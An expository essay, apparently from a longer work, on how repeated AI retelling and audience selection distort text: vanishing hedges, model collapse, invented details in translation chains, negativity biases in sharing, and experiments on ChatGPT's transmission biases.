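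The first text was an invented 195-word news story about a city's $4.7 million plan to renovate three libraries. An average of 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the story shrank to about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain, but the 6–3 council vote survived in 30 per cent of them. Hedges and attributed claims had a half-life of one step, and quotations and percentages lasted little longer. Rewriting the story for a human reader recovered almost nothing.

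An instruction to share the important parts also implies leaving things out, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model omits as unimportant than of how much it would omit under other instructions. Few real texts go through 100 retellings, but hedges disappeared so early that even a short chain would remove many of them.

### Moderate confidence for every claim

In a second study, the model made some texts more certain and others less. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, with language ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and converged near 4.4. The two most hedged texts gained an average of 1.7 points, and the three most assertive lost 2.3.

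One explanation is that the model treats both hedges and boasts as wording it can change while keeping the same subject. Removing "might" from "might help" strengthens a claim, while removing "undeniably" from "undeniably superior" weakens one. The model then restates what remains in its usual tone. In iterated learning terms, a score of 4.4 reflects the model's prior for how confident such a text should sound.

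This makes some texts more accurate. No claim about sweeteners and weight is as certain as a mathematical fact, so a moderate version of that text is a better guide to the evidence. The harm comes from giving every claim the same tone. Suppose one health claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true and another 30 per cent, and the original wording reflects this. If both sound moderately confident after retelling, readers can no longer tell from the wording which one to rely on.

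### Competing arguments and strong feelings

The third study used a balanced text about access to personal data, which presented three perspectives: the benefits of access, the risks, and the effect on public trust. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 perspectives remained. All the texts acknowledged a trade-off at the start, but only 59 per cent did at the end. Frameworks, numbered lists and instructions replaced phrases such as "some observers suggest". The texts came to explain how the issue works rather than describe a disagreement between people, though they contained little open advocacy for either side. The count of perspectives may overstate the loss because it included a perspective only if at least two of its keywords appeared, so it could miss a paraphrase.

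The fourth study combined four arguments in one text, about either denser housing or a controversial campus speaker. Arguments the researchers had classed as persuasive kept 25 per cent of their key terms, compared with 14 per cent for weaker ones. Arguments for and against were retained about equally. The environmental case for denser housing kept 34 per cent of its terms when it appeared alone but only 14 per cent alongside the other three arguments. A valid argument can therefore disappear when it competes with more familiar ones for space. However, the study used only eight arguments, too few to establish that competition generally hurts weak arguments more than strong ones.

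The last study followed social media posts about leaving a job. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, the two most emotional posts lost more than three points each, while a moderately emotional one lost less than one. Anger remained the main emotion in 94 per cent of the chains that started with it and anxiety in 96 per cent, but disgust in only 4 per cent. After the final rewrite for a human reader, only 27 per cent of the anxious posts still read as anxious, and most of the others had become hopeful.

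A model with these habits would tone down the bacon draft instead of spreading it. But the posts described one person's change of job, not a danger to the reader. Other chain experiments have found an advantage for negative content, possibly because they used different models, stories and instructions.

### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text and showed them either the originals or the retold versions. Readers of the original library story answered 81 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent for the retold story. (A table in the paper implies 87 per cent for the original.) Only 1 per cent of the retold story's readers could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. Readers of the retold story also rated it as less informative, so they had some sense that information was missing.

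Retelling made the sweetener texts more credible to readers, whether the texts started out hedged or assertive. On a seven-point scale, the credibility of the hedged text rose from 3.78 to 4.42, and people's willingness to share it rose from 3.19 to 4.20. Audience selection could therefore reinforce the model's tendency to remove hedges. However, credibility rose and recall fell for different texts, so the surveys do not show people trusting a text more while learning less from it.

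Readers disliked some of the other losses. Their rating of how fairly the campus text presented both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46, and retold personal posts seemed less genuine. So an audience might favour text without hedges but resist text without opposing arguments or feelings, at least on subjects where people expect to hear both sides.

### How rare forms disappear

Variety can also shrink across a whole body of text when models train on one another's output. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process in *Nature* as *model collapse*, in which rare content disappears first and each round's output is narrower than the last. It does not require an audience or a preference for any kind of content.

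In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) calculated how chance alone removes rare forms. Suppose a model produces M words, and a certain word has a probability of 1/M in each position, so it should appear once on average. The chance that it never appears is (1 − 1/M)^M, or about 37 per cent for any large M. If the next model learns only from that output and gives unseen words no probability, the word can never return. Even a word that should appear three times has a 5 per cent chance of vanishing. The process does not favour common words on average, because each word's expected share stays the same from one model to the next. Rare words are still lost over time, because any share they gain can disappear again, and a word that reaches zero stays there.

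Riis ran this process on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a simple model that chooses each word from the previous two. After 12 rounds in which the model's output replaced the entire text, between 41 and 47 per cent of the distinct words remained, but at most about a fifth of the distinct three-word sequences did. If the model had no record of what followed a pair of words, it used the last word alone, so common phrases replaced distinctive ones. When output replaced only a quarter of the text in each round, more than 80 per cent of the vocabulary survived. Reference data slow selection in a similar way, and *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) notes that Shumailov and colleagues expect genuine human interactions to become increasingly important for preventing collapse.

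A specific caveat resembles one of Riis's rare phrases. Many thousands of health summaries contain the words "raises risk by", but very few mention that the meat-eaters in one study smoked more. Modern language models give some probability to phrases they have not seen, so they should lose rare phrases less abruptly than Riis's model does.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on generated text for ten rounds. In one model, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 per cent of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Constructions that depend on context disappeared first, including rhetorical questions and clefts, which contrast one explanation with another, as in "It was the smoking that raised their risk".

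Keeping the 70 per cent of generated passages that a larger model rated best preserved the language's structure, but discarding 30 per cent at random did not. The model rated how well each passage communicated its content, rather than its resemblance to existing text, based on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

Riis draws a related distinction between *descriptive* and *normative* publication. Under descriptive publication, models release whatever is typical of the text they learned from. Every stable outcome is then text that a model with a short memory could have written, so planning several words ahead brings no benefit. Under normative publication, a standard such as correctness, quality or novelty influences what gets released. If the standard requires structure that a short-memory model cannot produce,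 that structure persists.

A summary's conclusion can depend on a caveat three sentences earlier. A health website could preserve that connection by publishing only summaries whose conclusions respect the study's limitations, but not by publishing the drafts that look most like other summaries. However, a filter does not necessarily select for quality. Riis warns that selection in open-ended prose may just reinforce existing social or editorial preferences. Ranking by clicks could do the same.

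Preserving variety would not necessarily remove a slant either. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) found that GPT-2's political bias kept growing over repeated training even when measures against model collapse worked. Different sets of neurons were responsible for the bias and the collapse, which suggests that the two have separate causes.

### When retelling invents

Repeated rewriting can make a text false, rather than just shorter and blander. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story originally described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. In the version produced after ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. After 100, a small car received $50,000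 in compensation for colliding with a rock, and there was an explosion.

Translation through French caused much less damage than translation through Thai. The researchers scored each text from 0 to 1 by the share of its claims that the original supported. When Llama translated news stories, the score fell by an average of 0.004 per round trip through French and 0.018 through Thai. The researchers suggest that models distort more in languages they encountered less often during training. In chains that used several languages and models, less than 8 per cent of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds.

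These results limit the claim that models mostly lose content, because a model may leave things out of a text it interprets correctly but fill gaps with inventions when it misinterprets one. The models in the experiment had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the invented explosion in the lorry story is a poor guide to how often current systems would make such errors. However, the experiment does answer the objection that Ghafouri and Ferrara's results came only from an instruction to condense. When Mohamed and colleagues told models to rephrase a text without losing any meaning, its factual accuracy still declined over repeated rewriting.

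The researchers also tested two remedies on 30 news stories with Llama. The first was to lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly over the first two round trips through French and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The second was to tell the model not to add, omit or change any details, which preserved more of the original than only asking it to translate.

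Neither remedy fully works for summaries. A low temperature makes later versions resemble earlier ones, so a caveat dropped from the first version would stay missing. An instruction to omit nothing would defeat the purpose of a summary, which has to leave something out. An editor could instead tell the model which kinds of content to keep, such as hedges, comparison groups and the source of each claim, but neither experiment tested this.

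### Whether a missing caveat makes a text false

Critics of this view can reply that text can become bland without becoming false. A reader who never learns that the city announced its library plan on a Tuesday does not believe anything false as a result. Some losses are also useful. When Riis added misspellings to Austen's novels, the process that removed rare words also removed many of the misspellings.

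The library story also contains a caveat whose loss would do more harm. In the original, Councilman Robert Tran, who voted against the plan, argued that its budget was "likely to increase". If he said so, that report is true whatever happens to the budget. If a model leaves out the councilman, the claim becomes "The budget is likely to increase", which is true only if an increase is more probable than not. If the model also drops the hedge, the claim becomes "The budget will increase", which is false if the budget falls or stays the same.

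If 30 per cent of such projects go over budget, the report of Tran's opinion is accurate, the second sentence is false, and the third is false for 70 per cent of projects. These errors appear even though nobody has added a fact or an alarming word. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the rapid loss of hedges could turn tentative claims into assertions in this way, but they counted surviving details and did not check whether the shortened sentences were true.

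The harm depends on which words are lost. A sentence can usually lose a date or a place and stay true, because these details only add information. Attributions, hedges and conditions restrict a claim, so a sentence that loses them claims more and can be wrong in more circumstances. For example, "Paracetamol is safe at the recommended dose" becomes false without "at the recommended dose". In the library story, hedges and attributed claims were among the first details to disappear, while the name of the city survived. That pattern is the best reason to count this kind of loss as a serious distortion.

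Readers who value caveats could slow the loss but, as with exaggeration, a mild preference may be too weak to offset the model's tendency to drop them. If there is no reference data, and a model drops the caveat from 1 in 5 of the summaries it retells and never restores one, caveats eventually disappear. To prevent this, readers would have to choose summaries with caveats more than 1.25 times as often as those without.

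## The view that audiences favour falsehood only weakly

If readers like caveats too little to keep them in circulation, their preference for falsehood may be weak too. Sceptics argue that retelling experiments exaggerate this preference. People who retell a story have to rebuild it from memory, whereas people who choose among summaries have the whole text in view. A bias that works through memory would therefore have little effect on which texts survive repeated selection.

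The sceptics also argue that people check what they hear and stop trusting those who mislead them. If both arguments hold, most of the distortion in the loop would come from the model's rewriting rather than from its audience, and the main remedy would be to make the model rewrite more accurately.

### The same stories retold and shared

Acerbi compared retelling stories with sharing them. He used the hospital story, which has a disgusting detail, and two others, one with a negative detail and one with a threatening detail. Each also had a neutral version. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in the UK retold the stories. In the second, 1,200 others read all three stories, each in a randomly selected version, and said whether they would share them. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and half sharing with friends on their favourite social media.

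In the table, a positive number favours the version with the negative, threatening or disgusting detail. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Type of detail | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.126* | 0.644* | 0.607* |
| Threatening | 0.098* | 0.231 | 0.165 |
| Disgusting | 0.040 | −0.370* | −0.061 |

The sharing figures are differences in log-odds, so they cannot be compared with the retelling figures. A value of 0.644 means the odds of sharing the negative version were about 1.9 times the odds of sharing the neutral one.

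Negative content had an advantage in both retelling and sharing, threat only in retelling, and disgust in neither. People who imagined posting anonymously even preferred the hospital story without the contaminated toilets. Acerbi ran each experiment twice, and when he analysed the runs separately, the attention-grabbing version did better in four of six comparisons in retelling but only two of twelve in sharing. He suggests that content may matter less in online sharing than in retelling, which could help explain why fabricated news spreads less than one would expect from its lurid subjects.

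The result for threat is less certain than it looks, because the retelling figures measure how much of the whole story survived. When Acerbi counted only the detail that differed, disgusting details survived retelling better than neutral ones, but threatening details did not. The negative story may also have done best because readers' ratings of its two versions differed more than their ratings of the other stories' versions. Participants did not post any stories, but said they would share one in 27 per cent of cases when anonymous and 18 per cent with friends.

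### What changes when people choose

Other studies also suggest that memorable content is not always what people pass on. Stubbersfield cites an experiment in which positive wording made people more willing to share arguments for vaccination but did not make the arguments more memorable. Acerbi notes that the kinds of news people read most generally differ from the kinds they share most.

Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015), in *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, ran a retelling experiment with sixty people. The material was urban legends about danger, relationships between people, or both, along with a plain description of how an English gorge formed. Legends with social content survived best, followed by legends about danger alone and then the gorge description. Thirty students then ranked six headlines by how much they wanted to read the story, and the six legends by how much they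 wanted to pass them on. Neither ranking significantly favoured any type of legend.

Thirty students are too few to rule out a preference. The ranking tasks also left out the gorge, so they did not test whether students prefer dangerous material to neutral material. The students did distinguish between individual headlines. The most popular headline, from a legend about a killer, had an average rank of 2.5 out of six, and the least popular had 4.8.

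People who retold the legends changed them, which people who only choose between texts cannot do. One legend ended with the explanation that a boy had "apparently" been the victim of a gang initiation. In most chains "apparently" disappeared within two retellings, and in a few the attack became a stabbing or a murder.

The clearest evidence against the sceptics comes from studies of disgust. Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, found that more disgusting urban legends lasted longer both when participants retold them and when they chose what to read and pass along. In tasks that required no memory, Heath and colleagues also found a preference for disgust, and Blaine and Boyer found one for threats, so memory cannot be the whole explanation. The preference for disgust may not be universal, however. Stubbersfield describes a later study in which Americans preferred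 to share disgusting stories but Indians preferred stories that evoked happiness and surprise.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in who receives the story. *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* reports online studies in which people were more willing to tell emotional stories to friends than to strangers or to acquaintances they disliked. Stubbersfield also cites an experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues in which negative content had an advantage when the receiver was absent but not when the receiver was present. They attribute this to people wanting to make a good impression on the person they are talking to.

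That explanation limits how far the sceptics can generalise. A person who clicks on a headline or privately rates a chatbot's answer has nobody to impress. If people restrain their negativity out of concern for the listener, results on sharing may understate the bias in clicks and ratings.

Even when people retell stories, bad news does not always survive better than good news. In *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'*, Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019) passed short stories about good, bad and accidental acts along ten chains of four people. In one story, either a thorn or a vandal punctured a cyclist's tyre. Stories that people judged more morally good survived more fully, while moral badness gave no advantage. A second experiment, with twelve chains of three, found the same advantage for goodness. It also measured arousal through participants'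 skin responses, and more arousing stories survived somewhat less well, though this effect was inconsistent.

Berger (2011, *Arousal increases social transmission of information*) argued instead that bodily arousal increases sharing. Both results could be right, since arousal might make people eager to pass something on but less accurate in repeating it. The experiments on moral content tested only recall, so they give no direct evidence of what people would choose.

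### How people guard against being misled

Even if lurid content attracts people, they may reject it once they suspect it is false. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation from others. They compare these to the attention of pedestrians on a crowded street, who trust one another not to collide but still watch where others are going and take more care when someone behaves oddly.

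Vigilant hearers judge whether a source is competent (has accurate information) and benevolent (wants to share it), and they compare the content with what they already believe. A reader might doubt the bacon draft of the heart study because the website has been wrong before, or because doctors rarely urge everyone to give up a food based on one study.

Vigilance towards sources begins early. Sperber and colleagues cite evidence that three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate in the past. Detecting a lie from a speaker's behaviour is much harder, even for trained adults, so a record of past accuracy is especially useful.

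Older research seemed to show that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told participants whether statements about the meanings of Hopi words were true or false. If the researchers distracted participants while telling them that a statement was false, participants tended to remember it as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what the words meant. When later researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as the claim that a certain man is a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

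That reply supports the sceptics' case less in a selection loop than in a conversation. Someone deciding whether to give up bacon has a reason to examine the heart summary and someone scrolling past it does not, but both readers' clicks count equally.

The theory also applies to writers. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) defends the claim that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant, against criticism by the philosopher Kourken Michaelian. If Sperber is right, honesty depends on listeners being able to penalise dishonesty.

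### The cost of sharing a falsehood

In *Why do so few people share fake news?*, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020) used four experiments to measure how much trust sources lose by sharing false news. In the first, 1,040 Americans read news stories from an invented outlet or acquaintance and rated their trust in the source on a seven-point scale. Trust fell by 0.98 points when a false story followed three true ones, but rose by only 0.30 when a true story followed three false ones.

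The second experiment used political news and had 1,532 participants. A false story lowered a source's rating by 0.95 points even when it favoured the participant's own party. Altay and colleagues also compared the ratings with those of real outlets, and only sources that had shared no false stories matched the mainstream media.

The other two experiments asked people how much they would want to be paid for their contacts to see a story: nothing, $10, $100, or $1,000 or more. Sixty-six per cent of participants wanted at least $10 for an average false story with no political slant, and 65 per cent did for false stories that supported their own side. People asked for more when the story would appear under their own name than when an anonymous account would post it, as one would expect if they were protecting their reputations.

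In the last experiment, 142 people were shown news about COVID-19. On average, 71 per cent wanted payment to share a false story, but 57 per cent also wanted payment to share a true one, so much of the reluctance was to share any news at all. About 43 per cent would share a true story without payment and 29 per cent a false one, which gave true stories an advantage of about 1.5 to 1.

If that ratio applied in the selection loop, the retraining rule would reduce false stories from half of all output to less than 2 per cent in ten rounds.

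The ratio comes from true and false stories that many people could tell apart. In a test before the experiments, readers gave the false political and general news stories an average accuracy rating of 2.35 and the true ones 4.16. The heart summary without its warning about smoking would probably look as credible as the complete one, and a reader who can't tell which version is distorted has no reason to fear for their reputation.

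Some people share stories they suspect are false. Altay and colleagues suggest that they may do so because a story is entertaining, could start a conversation, or would be so interesting if true that readers overlook its implausibility. Popular Science's *The real reason people share so much fake news on social media* reports another explanation from researchers at Yale and the University of Southern California, who argue that some users learn from platforms' rewards to share by habit, whether or not the content is true. Such habits weaken the penalty that the sceptics rely on, though they don't favour falsehood.

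### How much false news people see

Sceptics also draw on measurements of what people read. Altay and colleagues collect several estimates from before language models wrote much news. Fabricated news made up 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media diet and less than 4 per cent of the news circulating on Twitter in Europe in April 2019. During the 2016 US presidential election, 10 per cent of Facebook users shared any fabricated news, and 0.1 per cent of Twitter users shared 80 per cent of the fabricated news there.

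These estimates show that most people neither read nor share much fabricated news, but they are weaker evidence about people's preferences. If fabricated stories were also 0.15 per cent of everything outlets published, the figure would mean that audiences were indifferent to them. If they were only 0.05 per cent, people would be reading them at three times the rate that indifference predicts. Because language models make false stories cheaper to produce, a low share in 2016 or 2019 is a poor guide to the share now.

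The estimates also depend on a narrow definition. Altay and colleagues use "fake news" for fabricated information that looks like journalism but does not come from a normal editorial process. The bacon draft might qualify, but the percentage draft would not, because it reports a real study, however misleadingly. People could avoid almost all fabricated news and still get a lot of distorted news from reputable sites.

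A small group with little concern for reputation can supply a large part of the choices from which a later model learns, because the loop depends on the number of shares rather than the number of people sharing. In the COVID-19 experiment, the 14 per cent of participants who would share every false story under their own names without payment gave 44 per cent of all the "$0" answers in that condition.

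### Headline tests and false rumours

Two large studies of real behaviour seem to contradict the sceptics. One of them, *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023), used thousands of randomised tests from Upworthy, a website that had shown visitors different headlines for the same story to see which drew more clicks. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 per cent, and positive words lowered it. This is strong evidence about what people choose, because visitors had nothing to remember and did not know they were in an experiment.

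Sceptics can still object to the study on several grounds. The effect is small, and it comes from one site with an unusual style, whose tests ended in 2015. It also did not extend to threat, since words associated with fear reduced clicks while words associated with sadness increased them. This fits Acerbi's finding that negative content has an advantage in sharing but threatening content does not. Most importantly, the researchers did not measure whether the negative headlines were less accurate. A headline's tone does not establish its accuracy, since an accurate headline can report a drowning and a false one can promise a miracle cure.

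*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of reposting on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all for stories that fact-checkers had examined. False stories spread further and faster than true ones and were 70 per cent more likely to be reposted. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust.

Critics question how well these stories represent all news. Fact-checkers tend to examine claims that are already popular or doubtful, so the true stories in the sample were mostly ones that someone had doubted. Altay and colleagues therefore say the result shows that lies spread faster than "(some) truths". Vosoughi and colleagues tried to address this objection with a second sample that fact-checking organisations had not selected, and found the same pattern.

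In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false chains of the same size and found that most differences in shape, such as depth, disappeared. False stories therefore seemed to spread by the same mechanism as true ones, with each reader somewhat more likely to repost them. That higher chance of reposting still matters for the selection loop, because the retraining rule multiplies this kind of advantage.

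Smaller studies also suggest that audiences favour negative content. Stubbersfield cites a field experiment from 1991 in which researchers started positive and negative rumours on an American college campus, and the negative ones spread more widely. Another study found that people were more interested in reading negative news.

### Preferences too small to detect

Sceptics and their opponents can accept most of these measurements and still disagree about what they imply. A 2.3 per cent increase in clicks is trivial to a reader, but if the retraining rule used it as a weight, negative headlines would grow from 5 per cent of output to half in about 130 rounds. With the 70 per cent advantage in reposting, false stories would grow by the same amount in about six. Whether the smaller preference matters therefore depends on how often developers retrain and how much reference data they use.

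Acerbi notes that his participants saw each version equally often, whereas on social media a version that people share slightly more also reaches more people.

His finding on threat shows how easily an experiment can miss a preference of this size. The estimate for anonymous sharing, 0.231, was not statistically significant. Suppose 20 per cent of people would share the neutral version. At face value, the estimate means that 24 per cent would share the threatening one, an advantage of 1.2 to 1. In the worked example, the same advantage raised exaggerated summaries from 5 to 67 per cent of output in twenty rounds. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true figure for the threatening version could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 31 per cent, so the data are compatible with a slight aversion to threat, no preference, or a strong preference for it.

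The same reasoning applies to the study in which thirty students ranked urban legends. A result of "no significant difference" supports the claim that audiences lack a strong and consistent preference, but it would take far more data to show that their preferences are too weak to matter over many rounds.

### Texts without a record

Readers can be vigilant towards a source only if they know who it is and how accurate it has been, and AI text often comes without this information. When a person posts a model's draft under their own name, readers can judge the person's record but not the model's. If one in every twenty of a model's texts contains a made-up claim, a reader who sees twenty of them from a single outlet has a 64 per cent chance of meeting at least one such claim. If they notice it, their trust in everything from that outlet should fall. If twenty strangers each post one text from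 the same model, the chance is the same, but a reader who notices a made-up claim will blame the stranger who posted it and go on trusting the other nineteen.

Posting anonymously also removes the writer's incentive to be accurate. Altay and colleagues found that people asked for less money to share a false story from an anonymous account, and they note that conspiracy theories such as Pizzagate and QAnon first flourished on anonymous platforms. A writer who runs many disposable accounts has little reputation to protect. Even when a writer loses readers' trust, this may not affect the model, because the text that caused the loss may already be in training data.

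In preference training, raters usually compare two answers without names attached, so they have to judge the content against what they already believe, which can make their judgements less accurate. In the political experiment by Altay and colleagues, a source that had shared three false stories gained 0.48 points of trust for sharing a true story that favoured the participant's party, but only 0.06 for one that favoured the other party. The researchers call this tendency "vigilant conservatism" and argue that people are too quick to reject unwelcome claims, rather than especially gullible about welcome ones.

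Repeated selection by an audience like this could still produce one-sided omissions, because accurate but unwelcome statements would lose more comparisons than accurate and welcome ones. It would not produce many fabrications. The bacon-eater might reject both an invented miracle cure and the comparison group in the heart study, in which case vigilance would prevent fabrication but encourage omission.

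### One set of texts, four tasks

No experiment described so far separates all the relevant possibilities. Acerbi changed the tone of his stories but not their truth, Altay and colleagues compared true and false stories about different events, and the Upworthy tests recorded clicks but not accuracy. A decisive study would randomly assign people to four matched groups and give each group the same reports. One group would retell the texts in chains, another would click on headlines, a third would rate pairs of answers, and the last would share texts on real accounts.

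Each report would need several versions in which tone and accuracy vary independently. For the heart study, these could include an alarming but accurate summary, a calm one with an invented trial, and a calm one that leaves out smoking. Some errors should be easy to spot and others impossible to spot without opening the source. Only some readers should know who wrote the text and how accurate that writer has been. For the sharing group, Acerbi suggests having automated accounts post the different versions on social media and record how people share them.

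If the sceptics are right, distorted versions would gain ground in the retelling group but not in the other three, even when readers could not identify the source. If distorted versions lost ground only when readers knew the source, that would support the theory of vigilance, but we should still expect problems with unattributed AI text. If people chose the summary without its caveat as often as the complete one, audiences would be neither causing the loss of the caveat nor preventing it.

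The study would have to be large. Researchers need about 1,700 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 24 per cent in the share who choose a text. Acerbi had about 300. To detect a difference between 20 and 21 per cent, a weight of 1.05, they need about 26,000 per version. Few laboratories can recruit that many people, but a large website could reach that number in a day.

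## Do models retell stories with human biases?

Readers choose among texts that models write and rewrite, so both can distort a story. If models, like people, tend to keep dangers and drop reassurance as they retell stories, their rewriting adds to the distortion caused by an audience that prefers alarming text. If models tend to make stories calmer, the two effects partly cancel.

Whether a model shares its readers' bias would make a large difference over many rounds. Suppose readers are 1.2 times as likely to choose an alarming summary as a calm one. If the model also turns 1 in 100 calm summaries alarming each time it retells them, the alarming share rises from 5 to 82 per cent in twenty rounds. If the model instead calms 1 in 10 alarming summaries, their share eventually settles at 40 per cent. If it calms 1 in 5, they die out, because while they are rare, readers' choices turn 100 of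 them into about 120 and the model's retelling cuts those to 96.

Published experiments seem to conflict on whether models retell stories with human biases. In a 2023 study, ChatGPT favoured negative and threatening content much as people do, but in 2026 Ghafouri and Ferrara found that a newer model toned down strong emotion. The two studies used different models, instructions, texts and measurements, any of which could explain the conflict.

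### ChatGPT as a participant

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, registered their predictions in advance, then gave ChatGPT (the version of 9 January 2023) the texts from five earlier experiments on people. They told ChatGPT to summarise a story, make it shorter and omit information if necessary, then gave it its own summary with the same instruction, and so on for three steps. They ran five such chains for each experiment, with a slightly different set-up for the one on consumer reports, and counted how many of the original details survived.

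| Content that ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Advantage in share retained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Negative readings of ambiguous events | Other readings | 18 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 |
| Threats | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 |
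| Negative statements without a threat | Neutral statements | 7 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange content in invented myths | Other content | 8 |

ChatGPT was given a story that Bebbington and colleagues had used with people, in which a girl flying to Australia gets a seat in business class and sits near a man with a nasty cold. When it retold the story, ChatGPT kept more of the bad events than the good ones. It also mostly gave ambiguous events a negative meaning, such as when a man took an old woman's bag and could have been either helping or robbing her.

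The largest effect, and the hardest to interpret, comes from Blaine and Boyer's product descriptions. The researchers presented these as information for a friend who wanted to buy the product. One statement warned that a running shoe's strap could cause sprained ankles, and another that the fabric might smell. A sensible adviser with little space would mention the sprains first, so the result could reflect good advice as much as an attraction to danger.

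The effective sample is also smaller than the number of chains suggests, because ChatGPT gave similar answers each time it received the same text. Five chains that start from one story therefore provide little more information than one. Three of the five experiments used a single story, and another story might have given a different result.

Most of the change happened in the first step, and the text stayed fairly stable after that. A single summary would therefore be enough to introduce the bias. ChatGPT also favoured stereotypes from the first step, whereas people had begun to do so only later in the chain. ChatGPT retained gossip better than other social information, though people had retained both equally well.

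Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute ChatGPT's biases to its training text, because a model has no evolutionary history of avoiding predators or poison. People had already preserved and spread the content they found attractive, and the model learned from what remained. If that is right, audiences' past choices influence a model's retelling even before audiences start selecting AI text.

### Finding a model's attractors

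Comparing several models can show whether ChatGPT's behaviour was typical. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Each chain began with one of 20 human texts. The models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it.

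The researchers measured each text's length, its reading difficulty, its positivity on a scale from −1 to 1, and its toxicity, which here means rude or disrespectful language. For each combination of model, task and property, they then fitted a straight line:

value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start

An attractor is a value that the chain leaves unchanged. If a line with slope s and intercept I relates a text's starting value to its value after 50 steps, the attractor is the point where the two values are equal, I ÷ (1 − s). Its strength is 1 − s, the fraction of the distance to the attractor that a text covers in those 50 steps.

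For example, suppose the line for positivity has an intercept of I = 0.3 and a slope of s = 0.4. The attractor then lies at 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5 and has a strength of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A negative text that starts at −0.8 ends at −0.02, and a positive one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.66. Both move 60 per cent of the way to 0.5. If the strength were 0, texts would keep their original differences, and if it were 1, the starting value would not affect the outcome.

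Toxicity had the strongest attractors, quickly falling to almost zero for every model and task. Positivity depended more on the task. Texts largely kept their original tone when models rephrased them, but the two freer tasks had more positive attractors. Difficulty barely changed in the first step but changed a great deal over a whole chain. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

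Attraction was also stronger in tasks that gave the model more freedom. It was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased one. GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama, so some models preserve a text's original character better than others.

With both Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, but the method fits a straight line, which can have only one attractor. The estimated attractor may therefore lie between the clusters, where few texts end up. The measurements also concern wording, so a polite, neutral report of a poisoning would score as non-toxic. These results therefore do not contradict the finding that ChatGPT kept threats.

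### Preference training

Developers may have trained newer models to sound calmer. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by two small open models before and after preference training. Afterwards, sentiment varied 30 to 40 per cent less between summaries, because strongly positive and strongly negative summaries had both moved towards neutral. Training directly on the preference comparisons, without a reward model, reduced the variation by 25 to 30 per cent.

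Raters' preference for neutral summaries cannot easily explain how the variance changed with the penalty used in preference training. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, so a stronger penalty should preserve more of the original variation. But the variance was 0.210 before preference training, 0.184 with the weakest penalty and 0.073 with the strongest. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) also reports that, in eight languages, summaries by preference-trained models vary less in sentiment than their source texts, but that comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effect of summarising.

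The timing also counts against this explanation. OpenAI had already used preference training on the ChatGPT of January 2023, so the presence of preference training alone cannot explain the difference between the studies. When Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction and preference training, they found no clear shift in the position of the attractor for positivity, but the pull towards inoffensive language was stronger in the trained versions.

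A tilt towards the positive may also begin earlier. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), models rated how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money. Eight of the nine fully trained models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate them about equally. A version of Llama 3.1 that had learned only to predict text also rated gains as more intense. On a scale from −50 to 50, its fitted ratings were +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. The difference mostly disappeared when models rated several outcomes together. Since a story presents good and bad events side by side, the tilt may not carry over to retelling.

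### Instructions and chain length

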